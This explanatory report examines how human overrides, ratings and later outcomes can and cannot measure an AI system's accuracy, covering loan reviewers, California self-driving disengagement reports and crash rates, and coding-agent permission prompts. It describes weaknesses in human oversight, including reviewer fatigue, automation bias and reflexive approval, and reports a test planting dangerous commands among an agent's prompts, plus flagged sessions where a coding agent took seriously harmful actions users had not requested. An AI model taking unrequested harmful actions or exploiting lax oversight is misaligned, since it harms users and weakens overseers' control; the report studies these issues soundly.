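# Judging an AI system's accuracy from human overrides, ratings and outcomes

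## What a reviewer's decision can say about a model's accuracy

The output of many AI systems goes to a reviewer, a person who can accept, change or reject it. For example, a loan officer sees a model's recommendation before lending, a doctor looks at a scan on which a model has marked a suspicious spot, and a programmer decides whether to keep code that a model wrote. A reviewer who changes or rejects an output overrides it, and the override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers override.

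Organisations use records of actions, scores and later events to judge how often a model is right. The actions include reviewers overriding outputs and people appealing against decisions, sometimes successfully. The scores include ratings such as a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer. Later events include a borrower repaying a loan or defaulting.

A more direct way to measure accuracy is to draw a random sample of outputs, find the right answer for each one and count the mistakes. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated such audits on exam questions with an answer key, where OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 had got 80.54% right. They sorted its answers into groups by the model's reported confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With only 200 checked answers, the estimate was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points.

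Most work has no answer key. Choi and colleagues note that reliable reference answers can take up a large part of the cost of an evaluation. Some answers arrive late. IBM gives the example of a credit decision, which takes time to prove good or bad, and adds that the truth is sometimes impossible to get. Tests before release don't fill the gap. They mostly take place in controlled settings that lack the dynamics of real use, as the US standards agency NIST (2026) points out in a report on monitoring AI after release. The report also found that practitioners had no trusted standards for monitoring methods. Mondaq's summary of the report, *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, lists as one obstacle that reliable true answers are often unavailable at scale in live use.

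Overrides are available immediately and cost almost nothing extra to collect, since the organisation already pays the reviewer. In *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls analysing why and how often reviewers accept or reject outputs a key part of effective risk monitoring.

### The override rate as an equation

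People who oversee an AI system can fail to notice its errors and can also introduce errors of their own, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes. Two rates measure how prone a reviewer is to these mistakes. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that a reviewer rejects a wrong output. The false-rejection rate, *f*, is the chance that a reviewer rejects a correct one.

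Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, which is the thing one wants to know. Reviewers reject a fraction *d* of the wrong outputs, and this contributes *dp* to the override rate. The remaining 1 − *p* of the outputs are right, and reviewers reject a fraction *f* of those, which contributes *f*(1 − *p*). The override rate *r* is the sum:

r = dp + f(1 − p)

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives r − f = p(d − f), and therefore

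p = (r − f) / (d − f)

This works as long as *d* and *f* differ. If they are equal, reviewers reject good and bad outputs equally often, and the override rate is *f* however accurate the model is.

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used this idea in epidemiology to estimate how many people have a disease from a screening test that makes mistakes. Choi and colleagues apply it to people and AI models that check another model's answers. Their formula uses the share of answers the checker marks correct instead of the share the checker rejects, but the algebra is the same.

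### An unchanged model that seems to improve

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Its reviewers catch 60% of the errors and wrongly reject 5% of the good outputs. They override 105 outputs, 60 correctly and 45 (5% of 900) by mistake, so the override rate is 10.5%.

This is very close to the true error rate of 10%, but only by luck, because the 40 errors the reviewers missed nearly offset the 45 good outputs they rejected.

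Now suppose the reviewers tire. They catch only 20% of the errors and still reject 5% of the good outputs, so they make 20 correct overrides and 45 mistaken ones, 65 in all. The override rate has dropped from 10.5% to 6.5%, although the model hasn't changed. Over 1,000 outputs, that drop is too big to be explained by chance, so a manager who reads the override rate as an error rate will wrongly conclude that the model has become much better.

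A manager who puts the new override rate into the formula with the old detection and false-rejection rates gets an estimated error rate of (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 2.7%. This estimate is even less accurate than one made without the formula, because one of the inputs is out of date.

The attentive reviewers were correct in 60 of their 105 overrides (57%), and the tired ones in 20 of 65 (31%). In a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting a wrong answer automatically gives the right one, review improves the final decisions only if more than half of the overrides are correct. The model alone would have made 100 wrong decisions. The attentive reviewers reduced that to 85 (40 errors they missed and 45 correct outputs they overturned), while the tired reviewers raised it to 125. Kovrr's *Human in the Loop* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, also argues, without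 the arithmetic, that a reviewer who overrides often and is usually wrong adds errors while satisfying a control requirement.

Kovrr recommends measuring this share, which it calls "override accuracy". It's useful, but it doesn't measure how vigilant reviewers are. Suppose the tired reviewers also become more willing to let outputs through, and reject only 1% of the good ones. They now make 20 correct overrides and 9 mistaken ones, so 69% of their overrides are correct. That is a higher share than the attentive team's, even though the tired reviewers still miss 80 of the 100 errors.

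Knowing how often reviewers judge correctly overall doesn't help much either. The first tired team, which rejects 5% of good outputs, handles 875 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, while someone who accepted everything without looking would handle 900 correctly. Estimating the model's accuracy depends on the gap between *d* and *f*, and a reviewer can be right most of the time with hardly any gap. Choi and colleagues encountered this problem when they used AI models as reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's exam answers, but they calculated that measuring Claude's error rates well enough to correct for them would take about four times as many human-checked answers as auditing GPT-5.5 directly.

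### Automation bias

A low detection rate can result not only from fatigue but also from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. Expertise seems to offer little protection. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into crucial and even obvious errors.

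This means one can't find the formula's *d* by testing how many cases reviewers get right on their own, because overrides come from reviewers who have seen the model's answer. A dermatologist who would recognise a melanoma unaided may miss it after seeing that the model has labelled it benign.

The detection rate may also depend on how good the model is. Kovrr argues that reviewers of an accurate model learn, correctly, that checking each output rarely changes anything, and so they pay less attention. The post gives no data to support this, but if the reasoning is right, *p* and *d* tend to fall together. A declining override rate could come from a better model, less attentive reviewers, or both. Paulo Cavallo, who develops credit risk models, writes in *AI Governance Metrics Playbook* that organisations that track override rates often see them start at 3–5% and fall to near zero because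 reviewers stopped challenging the model, even though the model had not improved.

A steady override rate isn't reliable evidence of steady accuracy either. The attentive reviewers described earlier had an override rate of 10.5%. If the share of wrong outputs doubles to 20% while their detection rate falls from 60% to 32.5%, their override rate is still 10.5%.

### One equation with three unknowns

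The override rate is hard to interpret because it is a single number that depends on three others. All four invented situations below have an override rate of 5%, or 500 overrides in 10,000 outputs.

| Share of outputs wrong | Detection rate | False-rejection rate | Share of overrides that are correct | Errors accepted, per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (no errors to detect) | 5% | 0% | 0 |
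| 5% | 81% | 1% | 81% | 95 |
| 20% | 21% | 1% | 84% | 1,580 |
| 40% | 11% | 1% | 88% | 3,560 |

The top row is a perfect model with slightly fussy reviewers. The bottom row is a terrible model with reviewers who barely look. (The overrides are most often correct in the bottom row. When errors are everywhere, even a careless reviewer who objects to something is probably right.)

A 5% override rate is still compatible with any error rate from zero to 100%, even if we assume only that reviewers do better than chance, so that *d* is larger than *f*.

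Choi and colleagues state that if nobody knows how reliable the human checkers are, a single noisy label per output is generally not enough to determine a model's accuracy. Determining it requires further assumptions, several labels for each output, or rulings from a more trustworthy judge. This result is mathematical and doesn't depend on their experiments, in which they had the answer key and treated it as correct. An override is a noisy label because it is one person's opinion, of unknown reliability, that an output is wrong.

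Reviewing more outputs won't solve the problem if the reviewers' own error rates are uncertain. Suppose an organisation knows that its reviewers' detection rate is 60% but knows only that their false-rejection rate is between 3% and 8%. With an override rate of 10.5%, the model's error rate could be anywhere from about 5% to about 13%. Reviewing another million outputs would measure the override rate very precisely but would not narrow that range. Choi and colleagues show formally that the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes partly from the audited sample and partly from not knowing the checkers' error rates exactly, and that a bigger audit reduces only the first part.

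Weak reviewers make the estimated error rate less reliable, because the formula divides by *d* − *f*. For the attentive team in the example, that gap is 0.55, so a mistake of one percentage point in the override rate shifts the estimate by 1.8 points. For the tired team, the gap is 0.15, and the same mistake shifts the estimate by 6.7 points.

So the organisation has to measure how accurate its reviewers are. It can mix cases with known answers in among the real ones, or it can use adjudication, in which another expert rules on the cases where model and reviewer disagree. In the example, an expert would confirm 60 of the attentive team's 105 overrides, which shows that at least 6% of the model's outputs are wrong, but would never see the 40 errors that everyone accepted. To find those, the organisation also has to check a sample of the accepted outputs. It can then add the number of errors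 estimated from that sample to the number the expert confirmed, and doesn't need the formula.

Reviewers' decisions give direct evidence only about the outputs they reviewed. If a firm sends reviewers only the outputs for which the model reported low confidence, it will learn, at best, the error rate among those outputs, which is probably higher than the rate among the rest. Choi and colleagues connect this to what statisticians call verification bias. One can treat a user's thumbs-down as a rejection and use the same equation, but the problem is worse with user ratings because users choose which answers to rate.

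### "Healthy" override rates

Several guides for companies offer a fixed range for the override rate. Cavallo gives 3–8% for well-calibrated systems in stable environments. According to ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a rate that stays below 5% where some disagreement is expected may mean that reviewers are approving outputs without real review. MIF Explorer's *User Override Rate*, an entry in a library of product metrics, calls 20–40% healthy and recommends investigating rates below 10%.

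These can't all be right as general rules. A rate of 7% is healthy by Cavallo's range but suspect by MIF Explorer's, partly because the two count different things. Cavallo counts decisions that a reviewer overrode or modified before anyone acted on them. MIF Explorer counts outputs that users changed after first accepting them, and it acknowledges that this measure can't separate necessary corrections from stylistic changes. A user who rewrites an accurate paragraph to make it less formal therefore adds to the rate.

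Even if everyone agreed on what to count, Cavallo's range would misclassify both teams in the example. The attentive reviewers, at 10.5%, fall outside it, while the tired reviewers, at 6.5%, fall well inside. A compliance officer who relied on the range would investigate the team that catches 60% of the errors and pass the team that catches 20%. ThinkTech's 5% threshold would flag neither team. MIF Explorer's 10% threshold would correctly flag the tired team, but it would also flag flawless reviewers of any model that is wrong less than 10% of the time.

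The three guides' ranges are flawed because a healthy override rate depends on the model's accuracy, which the organisation was trying to find out. Perfect reviewers catch every error (*d* = 1) and reject no correct outputs (*f* = 0), so their override rate equals the model's error rate. For these reviewers, a recommended range of 3% to 8% assumes that the model is wrong 3% to 8% of the time, and MIF Explorer's healthy range would mean an error rate of 20% to 40%. With the attentive team from the example, MIF Explorer's range would mean an error rate of 27% to 64%. None of the guides derives its range from measured detection and false-rejection rates.

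The guides contain better advice than their numbers. Cavallo recommends tracking the override rate over time and investigating sharp falls as well as sharp rises. This would catch the drop from 10.5% to 6.5%, but it wouldn't show whether the model or the reviewers had changed, and it might miss a slow decline. ThinkTech acknowledges that a low rate could also mean a very accurate model, and suggests comparing it with the rate early in deployment, when reviewers were more vigilant. That is better than using a universal figure, although nobody knows the early detection rate either. Kovrr suggests considering the override rate alongside the time reviewers spend on each decision. If they approve nearly everything in less time than it takes to read the case, it's reasonable to conclude that they aren't reviewing, but the model's accuracy remains as uncertain as before.

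MIF Explorer also gives an example that undermines its own thresholds. A content generator has an override rate of 12%, and an audit finds factual errors in 35% of the outputs that users left alone. Of every 100 outputs, users changed 12 and left 88, about 31 of which contained errors. Between 31 and 43 of the 100 were therefore wrong, depending on how many of the 12 changes corrected real errors, and users caught at most 28% of the errors. The audit provides nearly all the information about the system's accuracy, and the override rate only widens the range.

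The UK regulator, the ICO, seems to have seen the problem, or has at least avoided it. Its *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, asks firms to log each override with the reasons for it and to set target accuracy rates for their testing, but gives no healthy range for overrides. The ICO guidance on individual rights addresses a different question, whether reviewers genuinely assessed the system's outputs. If they routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they did, their decisions may count as solely automated and face stricter rules. A reviewer of an excellent model could agree with it almost always and still meet that test by showing how they assessed its outputs. The details may change, because ICO (2026) consulted between March and May on updated guidance about automated decisions, following the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

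### Later outcomes

Outcome monitoring means checking a system's decisions against later events. It is attractive because reviewers' decisions are uncertain evidence of accuracy, and later events don't rely on the reviewer's judgment. For example, whether a loan defaults doesn't depend on how tired the loan officer was. *Under-reliance or misalignment?* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022) describes two weaknesses of outcome monitoring.

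The first is selective labels, which are outcome data that exist only for cases that a human decided one way. A lender can observe defaults only among people who received a loan. In a lending version of the running example, the model recommends all 1,000 loans, and 100 of them would end in default. The attentive loan officers refuse 105 applicants and lend to 895, of whom 40 default. Nobody will learn how many of the 105 would have repaid. The lender sees a default rate of 4.5% and may attribute it to the model, though the model's own error rate is 10%.

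When the officers tire, they lend to 935 people and 80 of them default, which is 8.6%. The same fatigue that made the model look better by its override rate makes it look worse by its outcomes. If overrides fall while failures among the accepted cases rise, one natural explanation is that reviewers have become less careful. The two measures together also narrow the range of possible error rates. Before the officers tire, 40 borrowers default and 105 applicants are refused who might or might not have repaid, so between 40 and 145 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Narrowing this range further requires estimating what would have happened in the missing cases, which researchers have tried to do for defendants whom judges kept in jail.

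The other weakness is that the outcome may be a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for what one wants to know. A lender wants to know whether borrowers are creditworthy but records whether they default. A responsible borrower may default after a natural disaster, and the records will then show a sound recommendation to lend as an error.

Proxies can also make a justified override look like a mistake. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of judges who see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. The score predicts rearrest, and young defendants often score as high-risk because youth is correlated with rearrest. Judges sometimes override these scores because they think youth reduces a defendant's culpability, which the model does not predict. An evaluation that treats rearrest as the right answer will count some of these overrides as failures to follow a correct recommendation.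 Guerdan and colleagues worry that an organisation might then train the judges to override less.

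## Self-driving cars: counting the times a driver takes over

A company that tests a self-driving car on public roads usually starts with a trained driver behind the wheel, who watches the car drive and takes control if something goes wrong. The test driver is a reviewer, and a takeover is an override. California required companies to report takeovers from 2014 to 2026, so there are public records of takeovers for more than a decade.

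California called a takeover a "disengagement". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, gives the legal definition. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For cars with no driver, it meant switching off the technology to protect the car, its passengers or the public.

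Every year, companies told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how many miles their test cars had driven autonomously, how often they had disengaged, and where and why. They didn't have to include tests on private roads, in other states or in simulators.

Dividing the miles driven by the number of disengagements gives miles per disengagement, which came to be used to rank companies. Claims Journal (2020) used it, along with total mileage, to name Waymo, Cruise and Zoox as the leaders in autonomous testing. Companies also advertised their own scores. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, announced a rise from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, promoted its 2020 score of 28,520. Yet The Robot Report noted in its coverage of Cruise's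 figures that both companies had called the disengagement reports misleading.

The latest reports run from December 2024 to November 2025 and cover more than 9 million test miles. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog, in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, worked out the rates for three companies:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
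|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

In its headline, the group misreads Nuro's average of 646 miles, which doesn't mean that the cars could never go 700 miles without a takeover. If the takeovers were randomly spaced, about a third of the stretches between them would have been longer than 700 miles. Zoox's lead is also less precise than it looks. With only 20 disengagements, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from roughly 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement.

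The California DMV warned against this kind of ranking when it released the data, saying that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies" (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, 2026).

### A safer car with a worse rate

Miles per disengagement, like the override rate, depends on the reviewer as well as the machine. The Robot Report, covering the 2023 filings, pointed out that each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement. Even official descriptions of the old rule differ. The Assembly's paper limits disengagements to failures and safety needs, while the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules describes the old one as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Two companies with identical cars could therefore have filed very different numbers.

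Suppose two companies each test a car for 100,000 miles. Company A's car makes 10 mistakes that would cause a crash if nobody intervened. The company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, so they catch 9 of the 10 mistakes and also take over 91 times when the car would not have crashed. That makes 100 disengagements, or one every 1,000 miles.

Company B's car makes 40 dangerous mistakes. Its drivers wait to take over until a crash looks likely. They catch 30 of the mistakes and take over needlessly 10 times, which makes 40 disengagements, or one every 2,500 miles. Company B's car drives two and a half times as far between disengagements as company A's, although it makes four times as many dangerous mistakes and crashes 10 times, compared with once for company A's.

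The choice of roads can change the rate just as much. A car might need a takeover every 500 miles downtown and every 5,000 miles in the suburbs. If its owner splits 100,000 miles evenly between the two, the owner will report 110 disengagements, or one every 909 miles. If the same car, unchanged, drives 100,000 miles the next year with 90% of them in the suburbs, the owner will report 38, or one every 2,632 miles.

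Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog took this as evidence that the technology was unproven. It may be, but harder routes or more cautious drivers could produce the same drop.

Companies increasingly test cars with nobody at the wheel, so there is no test driver to take over. They drove 552,895 driverless test miles in the year to November 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The Assembly's paper puts the next year's figure at 4.192 million, nearly half of all test miles. Consumer Watchdog's table seems to leave these miles out, since the total for its three companies, among the biggest testers in the state, is only 4.7 million. If companies remove the driver first on the roads where their cars do best, the remaining supervised miles will be harder, and a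 company's takeover rate could get worse as its cars improve.

Cars in commercial service were exempt from disengagement reports. Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between 2023 and September 2025, nearly ten times the test mileage used to calculate its rate in the table.

### What California collects now

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that ended the disengagement reports. It explained in the *Final Statement of Reasons* that the DMV had dropped them because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters on the draft had argued that companies were spending effort on reporting routine events that had nothing to do with safety. Companies must now report:

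- takeovers by a test driver in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably;
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely;
- hard braking during tests, if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more;
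- collisions, in the format that the federal government uses;
- total miles, in testing and in commercial service.

The narrower definition of a takeover should exclude most of company A's 91 needless takeovers from the count, but it may also exclude some useful ones. For example, a car can misjudge a cyclist's path while all its sensors and software work as designed. If the company doesn't class that as a malfunction or degradation, it won't report the takeover that prevented the collision. The count still depends on the company's judgement, now about what qualifies as a malfunction or degradation.

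Until the new rules, the DMV learned of immobilisations only from social media and the news, according to the Assembly's paper. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. Not every immobilisation is the car's mistake, though. In 2023, activists put traffic cones on cars' bonnets to stop them.

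Hard braking is the only new measure of the car's behaviour that needs neither a human decision nor an accident. But braking hard is sometimes the right thing to do, and the 35 mph threshold excludes many city streets. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that were, or might have been, serious enough for a person to report to the police. Of these, 31 happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less.

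There is also a case for keeping the old data. In 2020 Claims Journal called the mileage and disengagement figures the only standardised public measure of the technology in the US, and a year later The Robot Report called them the best information available. The new rules standardise other measures, which weakens that argument but doesn't fully answer it for small fleets. Human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied. At that rate, a driver would average 0.6 crashes over Nuro's 157,561 miles, so a record of no crashes over that distance would be almost no evidence of safety. Nuro's 244 disengagements, each with a location and a cause, at least show where its cars had trouble or its drivers got nervous. The DMV could have kept these reports and asked companies to list precautionary takeovers separately from system failures.

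### Crashes per million miles

Crashes measure safety more directly than takeovers, but a test driver distorts the crash record too. A driver who takes over in time may prevent a crash that would have exposed the car's mistake, and nobody finds out whether the car would have recovered by itself. This is the selective-labels problem that lenders face with applicants they refuse. Driverless cars avoid it because no one on board steps in, so every mile shows the result of the car's own driving. Their miles therefore provide the best crash data, though they can't be used to count takeovers.

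*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison. Waymo's researchers studied 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver. They calculated human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data, and compared eleven types of crash. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, according to the summary in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%.

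Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, independently reached a similar conclusion. They found that driverless Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

#### Crashes that people don't report

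Both comparisons have to account for companies reporting scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police. Waymo reported 372 driverless incidents over the roughly 50 million miles in the institute's study. That rate, 7.4 per million miles, would make its cars look far worse than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 64.

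That judgement is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of the 372 incidents belonged in the count.

Waymo instead raises the human injury rate, because federal researchers estimate that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to 74%.

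#### Choosing comparable roads

The choice of roads can matter more than unreported crashes. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes brings its benchmark down only to about 4.6, still more than three times theirs. (In Phoenix, the same step makes the two benchmarks almost identical.)

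In San Francisco, Waymo's method gives 90% fewer injury crashes and the institute's gives 76%. The results probably differ because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the institute averages over the whole urban area, including quieter places. Waymo's approach is better in principle, since cars should be judged against the level of risk where they drive, but it relies on a model of how risk varies between streets.

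Teoh and colleagues also couldn't compare self-driving cars with human drivers at the same times of day, because they had no hourly mileage for the humans. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, note that people crash more often at night, especially at weekends. If Waymo's cars do an unusually large share of their driving then, an all-day benchmark understates their advantage over human drivers.

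Neither comparison covers freeways. In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The low crash rates on city streets are not evidence against the DMV's concern about freeways.

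#### Rare events and other drivers' mistakes

Serious crashes are so rare that even 50 million miles can be too few to measure their rate. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the institute's study, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes either. Splitting the data by city can also leave too few crashes to compare. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that was based on two crashes.

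Injury rates also make driverless cars look safer than they are, because fewer people can be hurt when a car has nobody inside. In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, its car was empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only driverless cars with people inside raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between the two rates.

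A crash rate also differs from an error rate because it includes crashes the car didn't cause, such as when someone hits it from behind at a red light. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. The rate leaves out errors that don't lead to a crash, such as a dangerous lane change when the other driver swerves in time.

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish enough mileage data. California's new rules require mileage and collision reports from every company with a permit, so the DMV should be able to calculate the same rate for Waymo's competitors.

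## Coding agents: approved commands and merged code

California's takeover reports were hard to interpret partly because they omitted mistakes that test drivers missed. In 2026 Anthropic and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, each published a study of coding agents that also tested the reviewers.

A coding agent is an AI system that programs by reading files, editing code and running commands. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each action. The user is the reviewer, and a refusal is an override. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so the override rate is 3%. Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans.

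The rate for plans is 13 times the rate for commands, although Claude writes both. Claude may be worse at planning than at choosing commands. Users can also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, or because reading it helped them realise what they wanted. Few users have preferences about routine commands, such as how an agent lists the files in a folder.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a 97% approval rate is high enough to suggest many users approve commands by reflex. The rate alone can't show that, because it also depends on how many of the commands were bad.

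### Planting a dangerous command

To find out how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic used planted cases, which are cases with a known right answer put among real ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. They knew that they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approval did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.)

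143 testers refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6%, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but careless testers may also be overrepresented among the late cases. Each tester saw one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Someone who approves everything at a glance will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each command. Planting several commands per session would show whether individual testers get worse, though a tester who noticed the first one might start looking for more.

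Even a decline this large would barely change the override rate. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous and users reject 1% of the harmless ones. If users also reject 17% of the dangerous commands, the override rate is 1.16%. If they reject only 5%, it falls to just 1.04%, because most of the rejected commands were harmless. A manager would need planted cases to notice the change.

Anthropic's two figures can go into the formula that relates the override rate to the error rate, with 3% as the override rate and 13.6% as the detection rate. The formula also needs the false-rejection rate, and Anthropic's article doesn't give one. The answer depends almost entirely on what one assumes:

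| Assumed false-rejection rate | Implied share of commands that are bad |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22.1% |
| 1% | 15.9% |
| 2% | 8.6% |
| 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 0% |

So the same two measurements are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 22% of the model's proposed commands being bad. If real users in long sessions catch only 5% of bad commands, the upper limit rises to 60%.

Planting harmless commands as well would provide the missing false-rejection rate. But telling a model with 1% bad commands from a model with none requires knowing that rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, which would take more than 100,000 commands known to be harmless. Having experts check a random sample of commands directly would be far easier. If 1% of commands were bad, 1,000 checks would measure that share to within about 0.6 percentage points.

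Even the range of 0 to 22% is only an illustration, because it combines a rejection rate from real users with a detection rate from paid testers. The testers may have been less careful than real users because the code at risk wasn't their own. But the planted commands were blatant, and real users may miss subtle ones more often than the testers missed these. The two rates also measure slightly different things, since the test counted refusals of dangerous commands, while real users may also refuse safe commands that would waste time.

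Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. It announced in the article that, from 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans would by default use an automatic check instead of permission prompts. The check blocked 89% of the planted commands, which is impressive compared with 13.6%. But a check that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands its check would have blocked in the same test.

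The article also compares the two modes in real use. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This supports Anthropic's case for the change, though different kinds of users may choose the two modes. Because the sample included only sessions flagged as suspicious, neither figure is an error rate for Claude.

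### Users who approve more and interrupt more

Users can also stop Claude while it is working, which is another way to override it. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use this and other controls, which The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises. New users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of Claude's turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does in response to one instruction.)

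Both changes make sense if experienced users supervise differently. A beginner who checks each command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned off approval prompts has to step in while Claude is working. The same mistake therefore appears as a rejected command for the beginner and as an interruption for the experienced user.

A company that judged the model only by interruptions would see the rate nearly double as its staff gained experience, and the model would seem to be getting worse. If the company counted only rejected prompts, it would miss the objections of everyone who had turned the prompts off. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval is the default, so part of the shift away from it may come from users adjusting the settings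 to their taste. Whether they do so from trust or impatience, the new settings change the override rate even if the model stays the same.

Anthropic reports that by the summer, 62% of users had at some point used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The 3% rejection rate covers only the commands for which Claude Code still showed a prompt.

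Some interruptions aren't complaints. According to The Decoder, users supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). If the 32% share is the same for new and experienced users, new users interrupt to correct or inform Claude in 1.6% of turns and experienced users in 2.9%. In some of those turns, users are supplying facts they forgot to mention.

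Human oversight is also less common on complex tasks, where mistakes seem most likely. Among developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, some form of human oversight covers 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic tried to measure success more directly in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). A model read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judged whether the users had achieved what they wanted. The strictest measure also required hard evidence, such as passing tests. On comparable tasks, novices met it in 15% of sessions, and users with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject met it in 28% to 33%. An organisation that hires more novices would therefore see its agent's success rate fall. Managers did slightly better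 than software engineers on this measure. Anthropic notes that this may be because managers are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

Anthropic couldn't see whether people later used the code or threw it away. For open-source software, whose code and history are public, researchers can.

### Old patches as a test of the reviewers

In an open-source project, a contributor proposes a change, or patch, by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers review the patch and decide whether to merge it into the project's code. Benchmarks for coding agents usually judge patches with automated tests instead of maintainers' review. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real issues from 12 projects, and a patch succeeds if it passes the tests for its issue.

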